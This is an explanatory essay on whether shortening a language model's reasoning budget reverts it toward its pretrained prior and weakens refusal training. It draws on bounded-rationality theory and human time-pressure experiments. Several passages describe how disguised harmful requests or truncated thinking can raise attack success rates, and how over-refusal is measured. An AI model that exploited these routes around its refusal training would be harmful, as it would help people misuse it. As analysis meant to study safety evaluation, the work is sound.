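# Does limiting a language model's reasoning push it back toward its pretrained prior and weaken its safety training?

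## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). To make a chat assistant, developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. They also train most current models to write out some reasoning before answering. This reasoning takes time and costs money, so developers and users often limit it, which may make the model less safe. One reason to suspect this is a theory of bounded rationality in which an agent with too little computation falls back on its default behaviour. If a language model's default is what it learned from raw text, before it was trained to refuse anything, then limiting its reasoning should make it act a little more like a model with no safety training.

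### From base model to reasoning model

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and the resulting model is called a base model. It responds to a prompt by continuing the text. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) includes a prompt that asks the model to educate someone on how to commit identity theft with stolen credit cards. A base model might continue that prompt with a working guide, a list of similar requests, a news story about fraud, or an angry forum reply. Fortune (2022) described the same behavior in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which may respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more phrases like the request. The pretrained prior is the full set of possible responses to a prompt, each with the probability that the base model gives it.

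Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers set during pretraining, and produces a tuned model. OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described a method that many developers followed. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's own outputs, and another round of training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from safely doing what a user wants.

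Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer pairs prompts like the one about identity theft with responses that decline. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) distinguishes the statement of refusal in such responses from the rationale for it, and a training set can contain either or both. After this training, the model answers the identity-theft prompt with something like "Sorry, I can't help with that." Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a chat model of this kind has to decide immediately whether to refuse, because the first tokens it generates are already the start of its reply.

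A reasoning model writes out its thinking, also called a chain of thought, between two markers before it writes the answer. Asked how to commit identity theft, it might note what the request is, consider the victims and the law, and then refuse. Or it might treat the prompt as a puzzle about how thieves work, and then comply. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the markers are cosmetic; they let software separate the thinking from the answer, and a developer could train much the same model without them. Models learn to work through problems largely through reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the final answer. The basic method doesn't require training the thinking on safety, but some developers do so. OpenAI, for example, taught its open model GPT-OSS-20B to reason over written safety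 policies before answering.

### Ways to limit thinking

A reasoning budget is any limit on how much thinking a model does before it answers. There are at least four ways to impose one, and they differ in what they change besides the length of the reasoning.

The simplest way to limit a model's reasoning is to ask it to reason less. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message, but cautions that results can depend on the exact wording. Such a request doesn't cap the amount of reasoning. It also changes the prompt, so any difference in behaviour could come from the new words rather than from reduced reasoning.

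A reasoning effort setting is a control, such as low, medium or high, that the model learned to respond to in training. OpenAI offers values from none to max, depending on the model. Raschka describes two ways to build the control. A developer can fine-tune the model on examples that pair each effort label with thinking of the right length, or use reinforcement learning that penalizes every token, with a larger penalty at low effort. Either way, the developer trains the model to think briefly at low effort. The developers of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open model, trained a separate specialist for each thinking mode and then merged them into one model. A difference in safety between low and high effort might therefore reflect what the model learned at each setting, independently of how long it thinks.

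Effort settings also affect more than the model's thinking. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the control as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and it affects every token the model writes, including calls to outside tools. The same documentation notes that at low effort, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check during long tasks. If an agent does something unsafe at that setting, a skipped check may be the cause.

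In budget forcing, software outside the model counts the thinking tokens and inserts the closing marker when the count reaches the limit, so the model has to start its answer even if its reasoning is unfinished. The software can also extend the reasoning by suppressing the closing marker and adding a word such as "Wait". The limiter in NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* allows a 10% overrun by default so that the model can finish its sentence. Unlike NVIDIA's low-effort option, it still caps the number of tokens.

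How unfamiliar a cut is to a model depends on its training. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to give the original answer even when its thinking was cut at a random point. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba, says that the ability to answer from incomplete thinking was not explicitly trained and emerged by itself. Qwen3's procedure also adds a small confound by inserting a sentence before the answer that starts by citing the user's limited time. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *Entertain, then Cancel*, a study of how thinking changes a model's reading of words like "some", and ran their cuts both with the sentence and with only the marker that closes the thinking.

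The last option is to switch thinking off. In Qwen3 this means starting the model's turn with an empty thinking block, a format its developers included in training. Other models, such as DeepSeek-R1, have no such switch, so an experimenter can only force an empty block on a model that always thinks. The two methods can give different results even on the same model. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark of quick decisions about images, sound and video, some models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with an empty block forced under the thinking prompt than with the official off switch. Neither condition contained any thinking tokens, and the prompts differed only by a line or a flag.

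Turning thinking off does not guarantee that a model stops reasoning. It can still work through the problem in its visible reply, and *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models often do, especially on open-ended questions. Some leading closed models do not allow thinking to be turned off. Anthropic rejects requests to disable it on Claude Opus 5.5, and Google Cloud says it cannot be disabled on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Outside researchers can lower the thinking effort on these models, but they cannot test them with thinking off.

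### The hypothesis in three parts

The suspicion that short budgets undo safety training contains three claims:

- Less thinking moves the tuned model's behaviour toward that of its base model.
- On the prompts in question, the base model is less safe than the tuned model.
- The safety that fine-tuning added therefore falls as the budget shrinks.

Reversion means that the tuned model's answers become more like the base model's. To test for it, a researcher gives the same prompts to the base model and to the tuned model at several reasoning budgets, and checks whether their answers grow more alike as the budget shrinks. The test requires no judgement about harm, so harmless prompts work as well as harmful ones. An experiment without the base model cannot establish reversion, even if safety falls steeply.

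The base model's safety needs to be measured separately, and it may vary by prompt. A base model that responds to the identity-theft request by writing five more requests of the same kind has neither refused nor helped a thief. Fine-tuning may also have introduced a fault on some prompts, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. On those prompts, a return toward the base model would be an improvement.

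Of the three claims, the drop in safety is the easiest to measure, but measuring it reveals little about the cause. Safety need not fall even if the other two claims are true, since a model could drift toward its base model in tone and format while still refusing the same requests. It could also fall when they are false, because a short reasoning budget can damage safety in ways unrelated to pretraining.

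### Two measures of refusal

Most of the relevant experiments count refusals. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) defines the two usual measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts with which a model complies. Despite the name, many of these prompts are plain requests with no trick in them. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. A good model scores low on both. Either rate alone is almost uninformative, because a model can score zero on the first by refusing everything and zero on the second by answering everything.

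Suppose a model with ample thinking complies with 10% of harmful prompts (its attack success rate) and refuses 10% of harmless ones (its over-refusal rate). On a short budget, its attack success rate rises to 20%. If its over-refusal rate has dropped to 4%, the model has become more likely to answer any prompt. If its over-refusal rate is still 10%, the model has become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

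Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, puts a number on that difference. Kou and colleagues use it for their language items, and the arithmetic carries over to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses and F the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The invented model starts with a d′ of about 2.6. In the case where over-refusal drops to 4%, d′ is still about 2.6, and only the threshold for refusing has moved. In the case where over-refusal stays put, d′ falls to about 2.1.

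Both measures need prompts that the model might refuse at one reasoning budget and answer at another. If the test set contains only crude requests that the model refuses at any budget, the attack success rate will stay at zero and hide any effect on harder prompts. Ri and colleagues chose harder sets of harmful prompts for this reason. Harmless prompts pose the same problem. A model will almost never refuse a request for a soup recipe, but it might refuse a question about how to kill a computer process.

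### Rival explanations for a loss of safety

If a model complies with more harmful prompts when its reasoning budget is short, reversion to its pretrained prior is one explanation, but at least three others would produce the same overall increase. The explanations differ in where the loss of safety would appear and in how over-refusal would change.

| Explanation | Where a short budget raises attack success | What happens to over-refusal |
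|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Wherever the base model would comply | Falls, if the base model seldom refuses |
| Recognition failure | Only where the harm is hard to see | Stays level or rises |
| Unfamiliar format | Only where the model never trained to answer that way | No fixed direction |
| Shifted refusal threshold | Mostly on borderline prompts | Moves the opposite way to attack success |

Recognition failure means that the model complied because it did not work out that the request was harmful. Some requests hide their purpose in a story, a code or a series of innocent steps, and the model has to reason to detect it. The model's willingness to refuse need not change. The identity-theft prompt states its purpose, so on this account a model should refuse it without thinking and comply only when someone disguises the request. Thinking may also help the model recognize that some alarming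 prompts are harmless. If so, a short reasoning budget would increase over-refusal. To test for recognition failure, a researcher can present the same harmful request in plain and disguised forms and compare how much refusal rates fall when reasoning is limited.

Cutting a model's thinking short could also do damage simply because the format is unfamiliar. A model that has always finished thinking before it answers may behave erratically in general when software ends its thinking mid-sentence. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of methods for shortening thinking, warns that abrupt truncation may cause wrong answers even on ordinary problems. Qwen3 can be used to test this explanation, because its developers trained it to answer with an empty thinking block but not to answer after its thinking is cut off. If the unfamiliar format is to blame,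 safety should suffer when thinking stops midway and recover when thinking is off. Safety should instead be weakest with thinking off if the model is reverting to its pretrained prior.

A shifted refusal threshold is the alternative explanation hardest to distinguish from reversion. A short reasoning budget might make a model more or less willing to comply overall, without changing how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the model refuses more of both, that is evidence against reversion, because a base model with no refusal training should seldom refuse. But if attack success rises and over-refusal falls, both explanations fit, and researchers can't distinguish them by counting refusals. They could instead look at behaviour unrelated to refusal. Under reversion, the model's harmless answers should also become more like the base model's, for instance by continuing the user's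 text instead of replying to it, whereas a shifted threshold would leave those answers unchanged.

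## The theory of decisions under an information limit

The idea that an agent with too little computation falls back on its default comes from a theory called information-theoretic bounded rationality. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent finds the best available action, however long the search takes. The economist Herbert Simon objected in the 1950s that real decision-makers cannot search that thoroughly and settle for an option that is good enough. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) expressed this objection mathematically by penalizing the agent for every departure from a default policy. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that would be caught by a predator if it stopped to compare every escape route. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*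 (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest statement of the theory. All three papers are about agents in general and predate the current kind of language model.

### Free energy

Suppose an agent has to choose one action x from a set. Its prior policy Q gives the probability of each action before the agent has deliberated at all. The utility U(x) measures how good each action is. Deliberation replaces Q with a new set of probabilities, P, and the theory scores P by its free energy:

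F[P] = Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is the utility that the agent can expect if it follows P. The second is the KL divergence of P from Q, which measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its default. It is zero if P and Q are the same. The inverse temperature α sets the exchange rate between the two. When α is small, each bit of information costs a lot of utility, and only a large gain justifies leaving the default. (The names come from physics. In the 2011 paper α stands for the temperature itself, so its extremes are swapped.)

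The logarithm follows from three requirements that Ortega and Braun state as axioms in their 2012 paper. The processing effort needed to narrow down a set of options should depend only on the probability of the narrower set, add up when the agent narrows the set in stages, and be greater when the narrower set is less probable. Only a multiple of −log p, where p is the probability of the narrower set, satisfies all three. Finding one particular option among eight equally likely ones takes three bits, whether the agent does it in one step or halves the set three times at one bit each. Ortega and colleagues also describe an agent that draws options at random until it hits the target. A target with probability p takes 1/p draws on average, so the effort is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

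### The best policy at each level of resources

For a given α, one policy has the highest free energy. To find it, define

P*(x) = Q(x) exp(αU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) exp(αU(x)).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives αU(x) = log(P*(x)/Q(x)) + log Z, and substituting this for the utility in the free energy leaves

F[P] = (1/α) log Z − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/P*(x)).

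Only the last term depends on P. It is the KL divergence of P from P*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So for any positive α the agent does best with P*, known in physics as the Gibbs distribution. The agent multiplies each action's default probability by a factor that grows with the action's utility. If the default probability Q(x) is zero, P(x) is also zero, whatever the agent's resources.

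At α = 0 the factor is one for every action, so P equals Q. Ortega and Braun describe this case as an actor without resources, who follows the prior. As α grows, the factor for the best action grows relative to all the others, and in the limit the agent always takes that action, like the perfectly rational agent of standard decision theory. The claim that limited thinking pushes an agent toward its default concerns values of α between these two limits.

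The answer is the same whether the agent has a fixed limit on information, as with a real budget, or a penalty for each bit it uses. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) starts from an agent that can move at most K bits from its default and wants the highest expected utility within that limit. Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for such problems, convert the limit into a penalty of 1/α per bit, with α chosen so that the agent uses exactly K bits. A tight limit means a large penalty and a small α. If K is large enough for the agent to choose the best action outright, the limit has no effect.

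Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, cap the average divergence across situations, which lets the agent diverge more in the situations that need it. Capping each situation separately would generally give each its own α. A limit on thinking tokens is more like these separate caps, since it usually applies to each response individually.

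### From α to effort

So far α is only a number in a formula. What ties it to effort is a procedure called rejection sampling, which produces choices with exactly the probabilities P* and never requires the agent to compare all its options. Ortega and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Draw an action x from the prior policy Q.
2. Accept it with probability exp(α(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility that any action has.
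3. If the draw fails, discard it and go back to the first step.

An action with the highest utility always passes, since the exponent is then zero. A worse action passes less often, and α determines how much less. A single draw produces x and x passes with probability Q(x) exp(α(U(x) − U*)). This is proportional to Q(x) exp(αU(x)), so the accepted actions follow P*. The sum of these probabilities over all actions is p, the probability that a single draw succeeds, so the agent needs 1/p draws on average.

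With α = 0, the agent accepts any option, so it acts on the first one it draws. A higher α makes the agent choosier, so it needs more draws. Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a million options and a uniform prior. The number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to α, while the utility of the chosen option rose more and more slowly. The number inspected depended on how common good options were, so adding more options in the same proportions would not have changed it.

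The number of draws measures work, which can differ from elapsed time. Each draw passes or fails independently of the others, so an agent with enough parallel hardware could make them all at once and return any that passed.

### A model that can refuse or comply

In this example, an agent receives a harmful prompt and can only refuse or comply. Refusing has utility 1 and complying has utility 0. The table shows what the theory predicts as α rises, first for an agent that refuses by default with probability 0.2, then for one that refuses by default with probability 0.9.

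| α | Refusal (default 0.2) | Cost in bits | Expected draws | Refusal (default 0.9) | Cost in bits | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 3.2 | 0.985 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1.83 | 4.7 | 0.998 | 0.14 | 1.11 |

The row for α = 2 can be worked out from 1,000 draws from the default, which has a refusal probability of 0.2. About 200 draws are refusals, and all of them are accepted. The other 800 are compliances, each accepted with probability exp(−2), or 13.5%, which adds about 108 accepted draws. Refusals therefore make up 200 of the 308 accepted draws, or 65%. On average, the agent needs about 3.2 draws (1,000/308) per decision.

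The agent with the risky default loses most of its safety when resources disappear. Going from α = 4 to α = 0, its attack success rate rises from 7% to 80%. For the agent with the safe default, the same change raises attack success from 0.2% to 10%. A tight budget does little harm here in absolute terms, and attack success can't go above 10% however tight the budget gets. (Someone who deploys the model at scale may still care about the difference between two failures in a thousand and one in ten.)

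The two agents differ even more when both are limited to a fixed number of bits. With a cap of 0.16 bits, the agent with the risky default can raise its refusal rate only to 0.40. The agent with the safe default needs 0.152 bits to refuse every time, so it can be perfectly safe under the same cap.

The theory doesn't specify where Q comes from. Q could be a base model's response to the prompt, or it could be the tuned model's immediate response before any thinking, which fine-tuning may have moved far from the base model's. The claim about short budgets requires Q to be the base model's response, or at least to resemble it closely. If safety training has already produced a default like the 0.9 agent's, the formula predicts that a short budget will return the model to fairly safe behavior.

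The theory also takes U as given, and the example assumed that the agent values refusing most. Suppose instead that training left the agent with a utility of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, but with a default refusal rate of 0.9. At α = 4 it would refuse only 14% of the time. Limiting this agent's deliberation would make it safer.

### Harmless prompts and the choice of default

The same arithmetic also predicts how over-refusal changes. Suppose the agent's default is to refuse any prompt, harmful or not, with probability 0.2, and complying has the higher utility on harmless prompts. At α = 2 the agent refuses 65% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones, for a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2. At α = 0 it refuses 20% of both, so d′ is zero, and both attack success and over-refusal are higher than at α = 2. In general, each refusal rate moves toward its default as α falls, so over-refusal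 falls only if the default refuses harmless prompts less often than the deliberating agent does.

Gottwald and Braun show in the 2018 paper that if an agent must use one default in every situation, the best choice is the average of what it ends up doing across them. If one prompt in twenty is harmful, and the agent has ample resources to refuse exactly those, its best single default is to refuse 5% of the time, whatever the prompt. So a default of complying could arise just because harmful requests are rare, and it would produce the predicted loss of safety when reasoning is limited even if pretraining contributed nothing.

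An agent whose default depends on the prompt avoids the problem to the extent that the default already differs between harmful and harmless prompts. The theory allows either this kind of default or one that is the same for every prompt. The two imply different values of d′ at low budgets, which is another reason to measure the default directly.

### One number for every limit

Ortega and colleagues call it their central assumption that the many different things that can limit an agent's deliberation "can ultimately be condensed into the single parameter α". If that is right, asking a model to be brief, lowering its effort setting, cutting its thinking short and switching thinking off should all move it along the same curve, and differ only in how far they move it.

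The argument for this form of cost starts from physics. Any agent is a physical system, so it can't process information without changing its physical state. To confine a gas molecule to a fraction p of its box, a piston has to do work proportional to −log p. The 2012 paper by Ortega and Braun compares this with setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions. Each operation fixes the same number of bits, though moving a train takes far more energy than pushing a molecule. On this view, the device determines how much energy each bit takes, but the cost is always proportional to −log p.

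That argument is very general, and I don't think anyone should rest a prediction about chatbots on it alone.

Gottwald and Braun (2019) offer a more practical defence in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*. They note that many working models of limited decision-making already have an adjustable parameter of this sort, such as the time allowed for gathering evidence, the number of random samples or the number of simulated futures.

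The same paper also considers agents that cannot reach every policy, for example because they can adjust only a few parameters. Such an agent picks the best policy it can reach, which need not be the Gibbs solution for any value of α. Two limits that restrict the agent in different ways could therefore lead to different behaviour, even if the agent uses the same amount of information under both.

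For decisions with several steps, both the 2012 and the 2015 papers let α vary from one step to the next, since an agent may deliberate hard about one move and barely at all about another. Ortega and colleagues prove that such a problem is equivalent to one with a single α, but the conversion changes the rewards. Even in one step, α and U are hard to separate, because doubling the gap in utility between refusing and complying has the same effect on the choice as doubling α. A researcher who sees more refusals at a longer budget can therefore attribute the increase to the extra resources only by assuming that the utilities stayed the same.

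### KL divergence as a stand-in for time and memory

A thinking budget is measured in tokens, but the theory measures the limit in bits of divergence from the default. Gottwald and Braun (2018) justify using bits on the grounds that any resource must increase with the amount of information processed, which KL divergence measures. That is reasonable, but it doesn't determine how many tokens each bit requires, and the number can vary enormously with the method. For example, finding one entry in a sorted list of 1,024 reduces uncertainty by ten bits, but an agent may need about a thousand comparisons if it checks the entries one by one and only about ten if it keeps halving the list.

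The number of tokens a model writes is an even looser measure of information cost. A model can write a thousand tokens of thinking and end up with exactly the probabilities it started with, which is an information cost of zero bits. The number of draws doesn't match the information cost exactly either. In the refusal example at α = 4, the information cost is 1.83 bits, while the logarithm of the expected number of draws is 2.2. Ortega and colleagues concede that the exact relation between their information costs and the usual measures of computation (time and memory) is unknown.

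In a 2019 paper, Gottwald and Braun asked what properties any reasonable measure of the resources used in a decision must have. They require only that the measure increase whenever the agent shifts probability in a way that reduces its uncertainty relative to the default. Many functions meet this requirement, and for a broad class of them, deciding in one step uses at least as many resources as deciding in stages, so a better search strategy can save resources. KL divergence is the exception, because its total is the same however the agent divides up the decision. They suggest that it may therefore represent the minimum resources a decision requires, whatever the strategy, but they leave a full proof as an open problem.

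They did prove, more usefully for testing, that as α rises along the path of Gibbs solutions, the agent's uncertainty relative to its default falls, as measured by every cost function they allow. So the predicted direction holds even if KL divergence is the wrong measure, but the predicted path does not. In an illustration with three options, they traced the best policies under KL divergence and two other cost functions. All three paths ran from the same default to the same best action but curved differently.

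If a model can only refuse or comply, its behavior can change along only one path, because only the probability of refusing can vary. Counting refusals therefore can't show whether KL divergence is the right penalty, however many budgets a researcher tries. Testing that requires at least three kinds of response, such as refusing, complying in full, and giving a partial or cautious answer.

### Interrupted agents and meta-reasoning

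*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes an agent that tries to maximize expected utility alone but runs out of resources before it finishes. Only to an outside observer does the agent seem to have been maximizing free energy. In this account, the agent does not weigh the benefit of thinking against the resources it uses, even though the free energy formula looks like a description of an agent that does.

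Ortega and colleagues insist on this because the obvious alternative, meta-reasoning, leads to an infinite regress. In meta-reasoning, the agent considers the cost of its own deliberation, so it maximizes U − C, where C is the cost of working out what to do. But maximizing U − C is itself a decision problem, usually harder than the original, and solving it has its own cost. Including that cost creates a third problem, and so on. They conclude that no agent can take full account of its own resources. They allow that agents may still reason about costs in practice, and reject meta-reasoning only as a definition of bounded rationality.

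There are other ways out of the regress. Under bounded optimality, an approach from computer science, the goal is the program that performs best on a particular machine, so the designer can do the optimizing instead of the agent. The 2019 paper by Gottwald and Braun brings some meta-reasoning into the theory itself. When an agent first chooses which problem to work on and then solves it, it should value each problem by its free energy, which already accounts for the processing needed to solve it.

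For language models, the interruption account fits budget forcing fairly well, because the model may have no warning that its reasoning will be cut off. It fits an effort setting less well, because the limit is part of what the model learned in training.

Even for a sudden interruption, the formula is only an approximation. The expected number of draws is an average, and at α = 4 the agent with the risky default needs 13 draws to be 95% sure of accepting one. If software stops it after five draws and makes it act on the latest, about 30% of the time it will have accepted none. The latest draw will then be a compliance, because the agent never rejects a refusal. This lowers its overall refusal rate from 0.93 to 0.65. Ortega and Braun (2012) study a different searcher, which keeps the best option found so far, and prove that its choices approach the Gibbs solution as the number of draws grows.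 With only a few draws, as under a short budget, the proof's error bound can exceed one, and it then guarantees nothing.

Both of these searchers stay between the default and the best action, but an agent that considers things in a set order might not. If it works out how to be useful before it considers the harm, stopping it halfway could make it more likely to comply than if it had never started deliberating. In the theory, when refusal is the best action, no positive α gives a refusal rate below the default's. The theory in this form is therefore wrong about any model that refuses less often after a little thinking than it does by default.

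A good fit to the formula would not by itself show that limited computation explains a model's behavior. Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy, someone can construct an objective that the policy maximizes. The formula can also be derived without assuming scarce computation. Ortega and Lee show that maximizing free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary who is penalized for lowering the agent's rewards, so randomizing protects the agent. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the number of observations in place of α, and so does a common fine-tuning objective. Psychologists have also fitted the formula to the behavior of people under time pressure. For a language model, the informative test is to measure Q separately, keep the prompts and training fixed, and see whether changing the budget alone moves the answers along the predicted path.

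## How limits on people differ from limits on a transformer

Two experiments tested the theory by limiting people's decision time and fitting the free-energy formula to their choices. Psychologists have also run many experiments on whether people treat others worse when rushed. This evidence applies to language models only if time pressure affects people the way a short reasoning budget affects a model.

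### Puzzles and reaching movements

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave 30 people a puzzle made of six patches of black and white circles. Participants had to color three central circles so that at least one of them matched each patch in color and position. There were eight possible answers, only one of them right. After 90 ten-second practice trials on four puzzles, participants did 285 test trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They could change their answer until the trial ended, and they didn't know in advance how long it would last. (A warning did appear one second before the end, which in the shortest trials was a quarter of a second after the start.)

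The less time people had, the less their answers depended on the puzzle and the more they resembled a fixed set of favorites. The fitted α rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time allowed. The formula's predictions differed from the observed choices by 0.035 bits on average. A version with no default, in which an agent without resources picks all eight answers equally often, differed by 0.050 bits. Ortega and Stocker conclude that people gradually fall back on a default as they have less time.

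Their measure of the default is how often each participant chose each answer across the whole test. It therefore comes from the same choices that the formula has to explain, including the unhurried ones, and it gives the better-fitting version seven extra numbers. Participants also largely learned this default during the experiment. They favored the solution to the most common puzzle, and chose it slightly more often than the mix of puzzles warranted. They also overused the all-black and all-white answers, which may reflect a taste for simple patterns they already had. If practice on the puzzles is the human counterpart of fine-tuning, then people short of time fell back mostly on what fine-tuning had taught them.

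Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, studied a simpler skill. Ten people held the handle of a robotic arm and reached for whichever of four overlapping targets lit up. They always had 300 milliseconds to make the movement, so only the planning time varied. They had up to 300 milliseconds to start moving in the slower condition and a personal limit in the faster one, tight enough that they missed it in about a fifth of practice trials. Reaction times averaged 202 milliseconds in the slower condition and 154 in the faster one. With less time to plan, people's movements were more scattered and hit the target less often. The movements also carried less information about which target had lit up, 1.42 bits instead of 1.56, a difference of about three bits per extra second of planning.

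Schach and colleagues acknowledge that most theories of decision-making predict that people do better with more time, so the loss of precision is weak evidence for this theory in particular. Their stronger evidence is that people came close to the best performance the theory allows for the information they used. When all four targets were equally likely, participants achieved more than 92% of the possible gain over moving without any information.

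The default in this study is a person's average pattern of movements over all the targets, assuming that people had adapted fully to how often each one lit up. Schach and colleagues didn't observe the default directly because that would take trials with almost no time to respond, and people might then do nothing instead of acting on it. A language model's default is easier to observe, since many models will answer without thinking and researchers can often run the base model as well.

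### Haste and moral conduct

Neither experiment gave anyone a reason to behave badly. In the best-known study that did, published by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak in 2012, four players each received $4 and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player got back only 50 cents of each dollar they contributed, but all four would double their money if everyone contributed everything. Players who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than those who had to wait at least ten seconds.

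Rand and colleagues explained this with the social heuristics hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people learn from experience to default to whatever usually benefits them in daily life, which for many is cooperation. Deliberation then reveals that selfishness earns more in a single anonymous game. The default can differ from person to person, and the researchers inferred it from the hurried choices without measuring it separately. Cooperation is also the more generous option, so haste should improve people's behavior, whereas under the hypothesis about language models it should make behavior worse.

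In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. Hurried players gave 0.37 percentage points less than delayed ones, whereas in the original data they had given 8.6 points more.

In the replication, 65.9% of the hurried players missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the delayed players answered too soon. Rand and colleagues had originally dropped everyone who broke the time limit, and doing the same here brought back a difference of 10.37 points. Dropping players could produce a gap of that size even if the time limit changed nobody's choice. Suppose half of all players are quick and give 60% of their money, and the other half are slow and give 40%. If only the quick players meet the deadline, the hurried group averages 60% once the others are dropped. The delayed group, where almost everyone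 complies, averages about 50%.

Pooling many experiments gives a similar result. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies that used time pressure or other ways of encouraging intuition, and it supported the hypothesis that intuition makes people more cooperative. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, including people who had missed their time limits. Encouraging intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 points overall, but without six experiments that told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason, the effect was 1 point and not statistically significant. The effect of time pressure was about 0.6 points, also not significant. Kvarven and colleagues calculate that a single study would need more than 50,000 participants to reliably detect a true effect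 of 1 point.

A few results still suggest that time pressure increases cooperation. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) found this effect in an experiment designed to make people keep to the time limit, and its authors had no ties to Rand's group. But Kvarven and colleagues included that study in their analysis, and across all the studies they found no clear sign that better compliance goes with larger effects.

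The evidence on other kinds of conduct is also mixed:

- On giving money away, *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2018) pooled 22 experiments with more than 12,000 people and found an overall effect very close to zero.
- On cheating, *Does Honesty Require Time?* reports two preregistered replications, with 428 and 297 participants, of an experiment in which haste had made 72 people cheat more. Neither found the effect.
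- On lying more broadly, *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) found in a meta-analysis that encouraging intuition raised the odds of lying by nearly half when the victim was abstract. When the lie hurt a concrete person, there was no significant effect.

*The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), a meta-analysis covering several kinds of social decision, finds that intuition favors self-protection. People avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when they risk being harmed themselves), and dislike ending up with less than others. If that is right, people are by default neither generally kind nor generally selfish, and the effect of haste will depend on the situation.

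These null results don't refute the theory of bounded rationality. Averages would barely move if people's defaults differed and cancelled out, or if most people's considered choice matched their default. The time limits may also have been too loose. Capraro (2019) points out in an earlier literature review that players could spend as long as they liked on the instructions before the ten-second clock started. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024) found in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test* that time limits do hinder deliberation on another task, answering questions with a tempting wrong answer.

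*Rethinking spontaneous giving* describes an experiment that applied the time limit to the instruction screen. Under this much tighter limit, people cooperated less. They may have fallen back on a selfish default, or they may have been too rushed to understand the game. In experiments on language models, it is similarly hard to tell whether a model has reverted to its pretrained prior or failed to recognize the situation it was in.

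### Differences between a hurried person and a short budget

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Even with thinking switched off, it sends the whole prompt through every layer. A hurried person has to read and think within the same time limit, so they may not finish reading the question. They can also abandon an evaluation halfway, for instance after checking three of the six patches in a puzzle. A standard transformer can't stop partway through its layers, and budget forcing interrupts it only between tokens. Some of the damage that haste does to people therefore has no counterpart in the model. This weakens the inference from people to models but doesn't rule it out, because the model still loses whatever it would have worked out in the missing tokens.

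The difference in weights is more serious. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the model uses the changed weights from the first token of the prompt. No earlier stage runs on the pretrained weights, so even an answer given without any reasoning comes from the fine-tuned model. Limited computation therefore doesn't imply that the model falls back on its pretrained prior. Its quick answers might still resemble the base model's if fine-tuning changed them very little, but researchers have to measure that in models.

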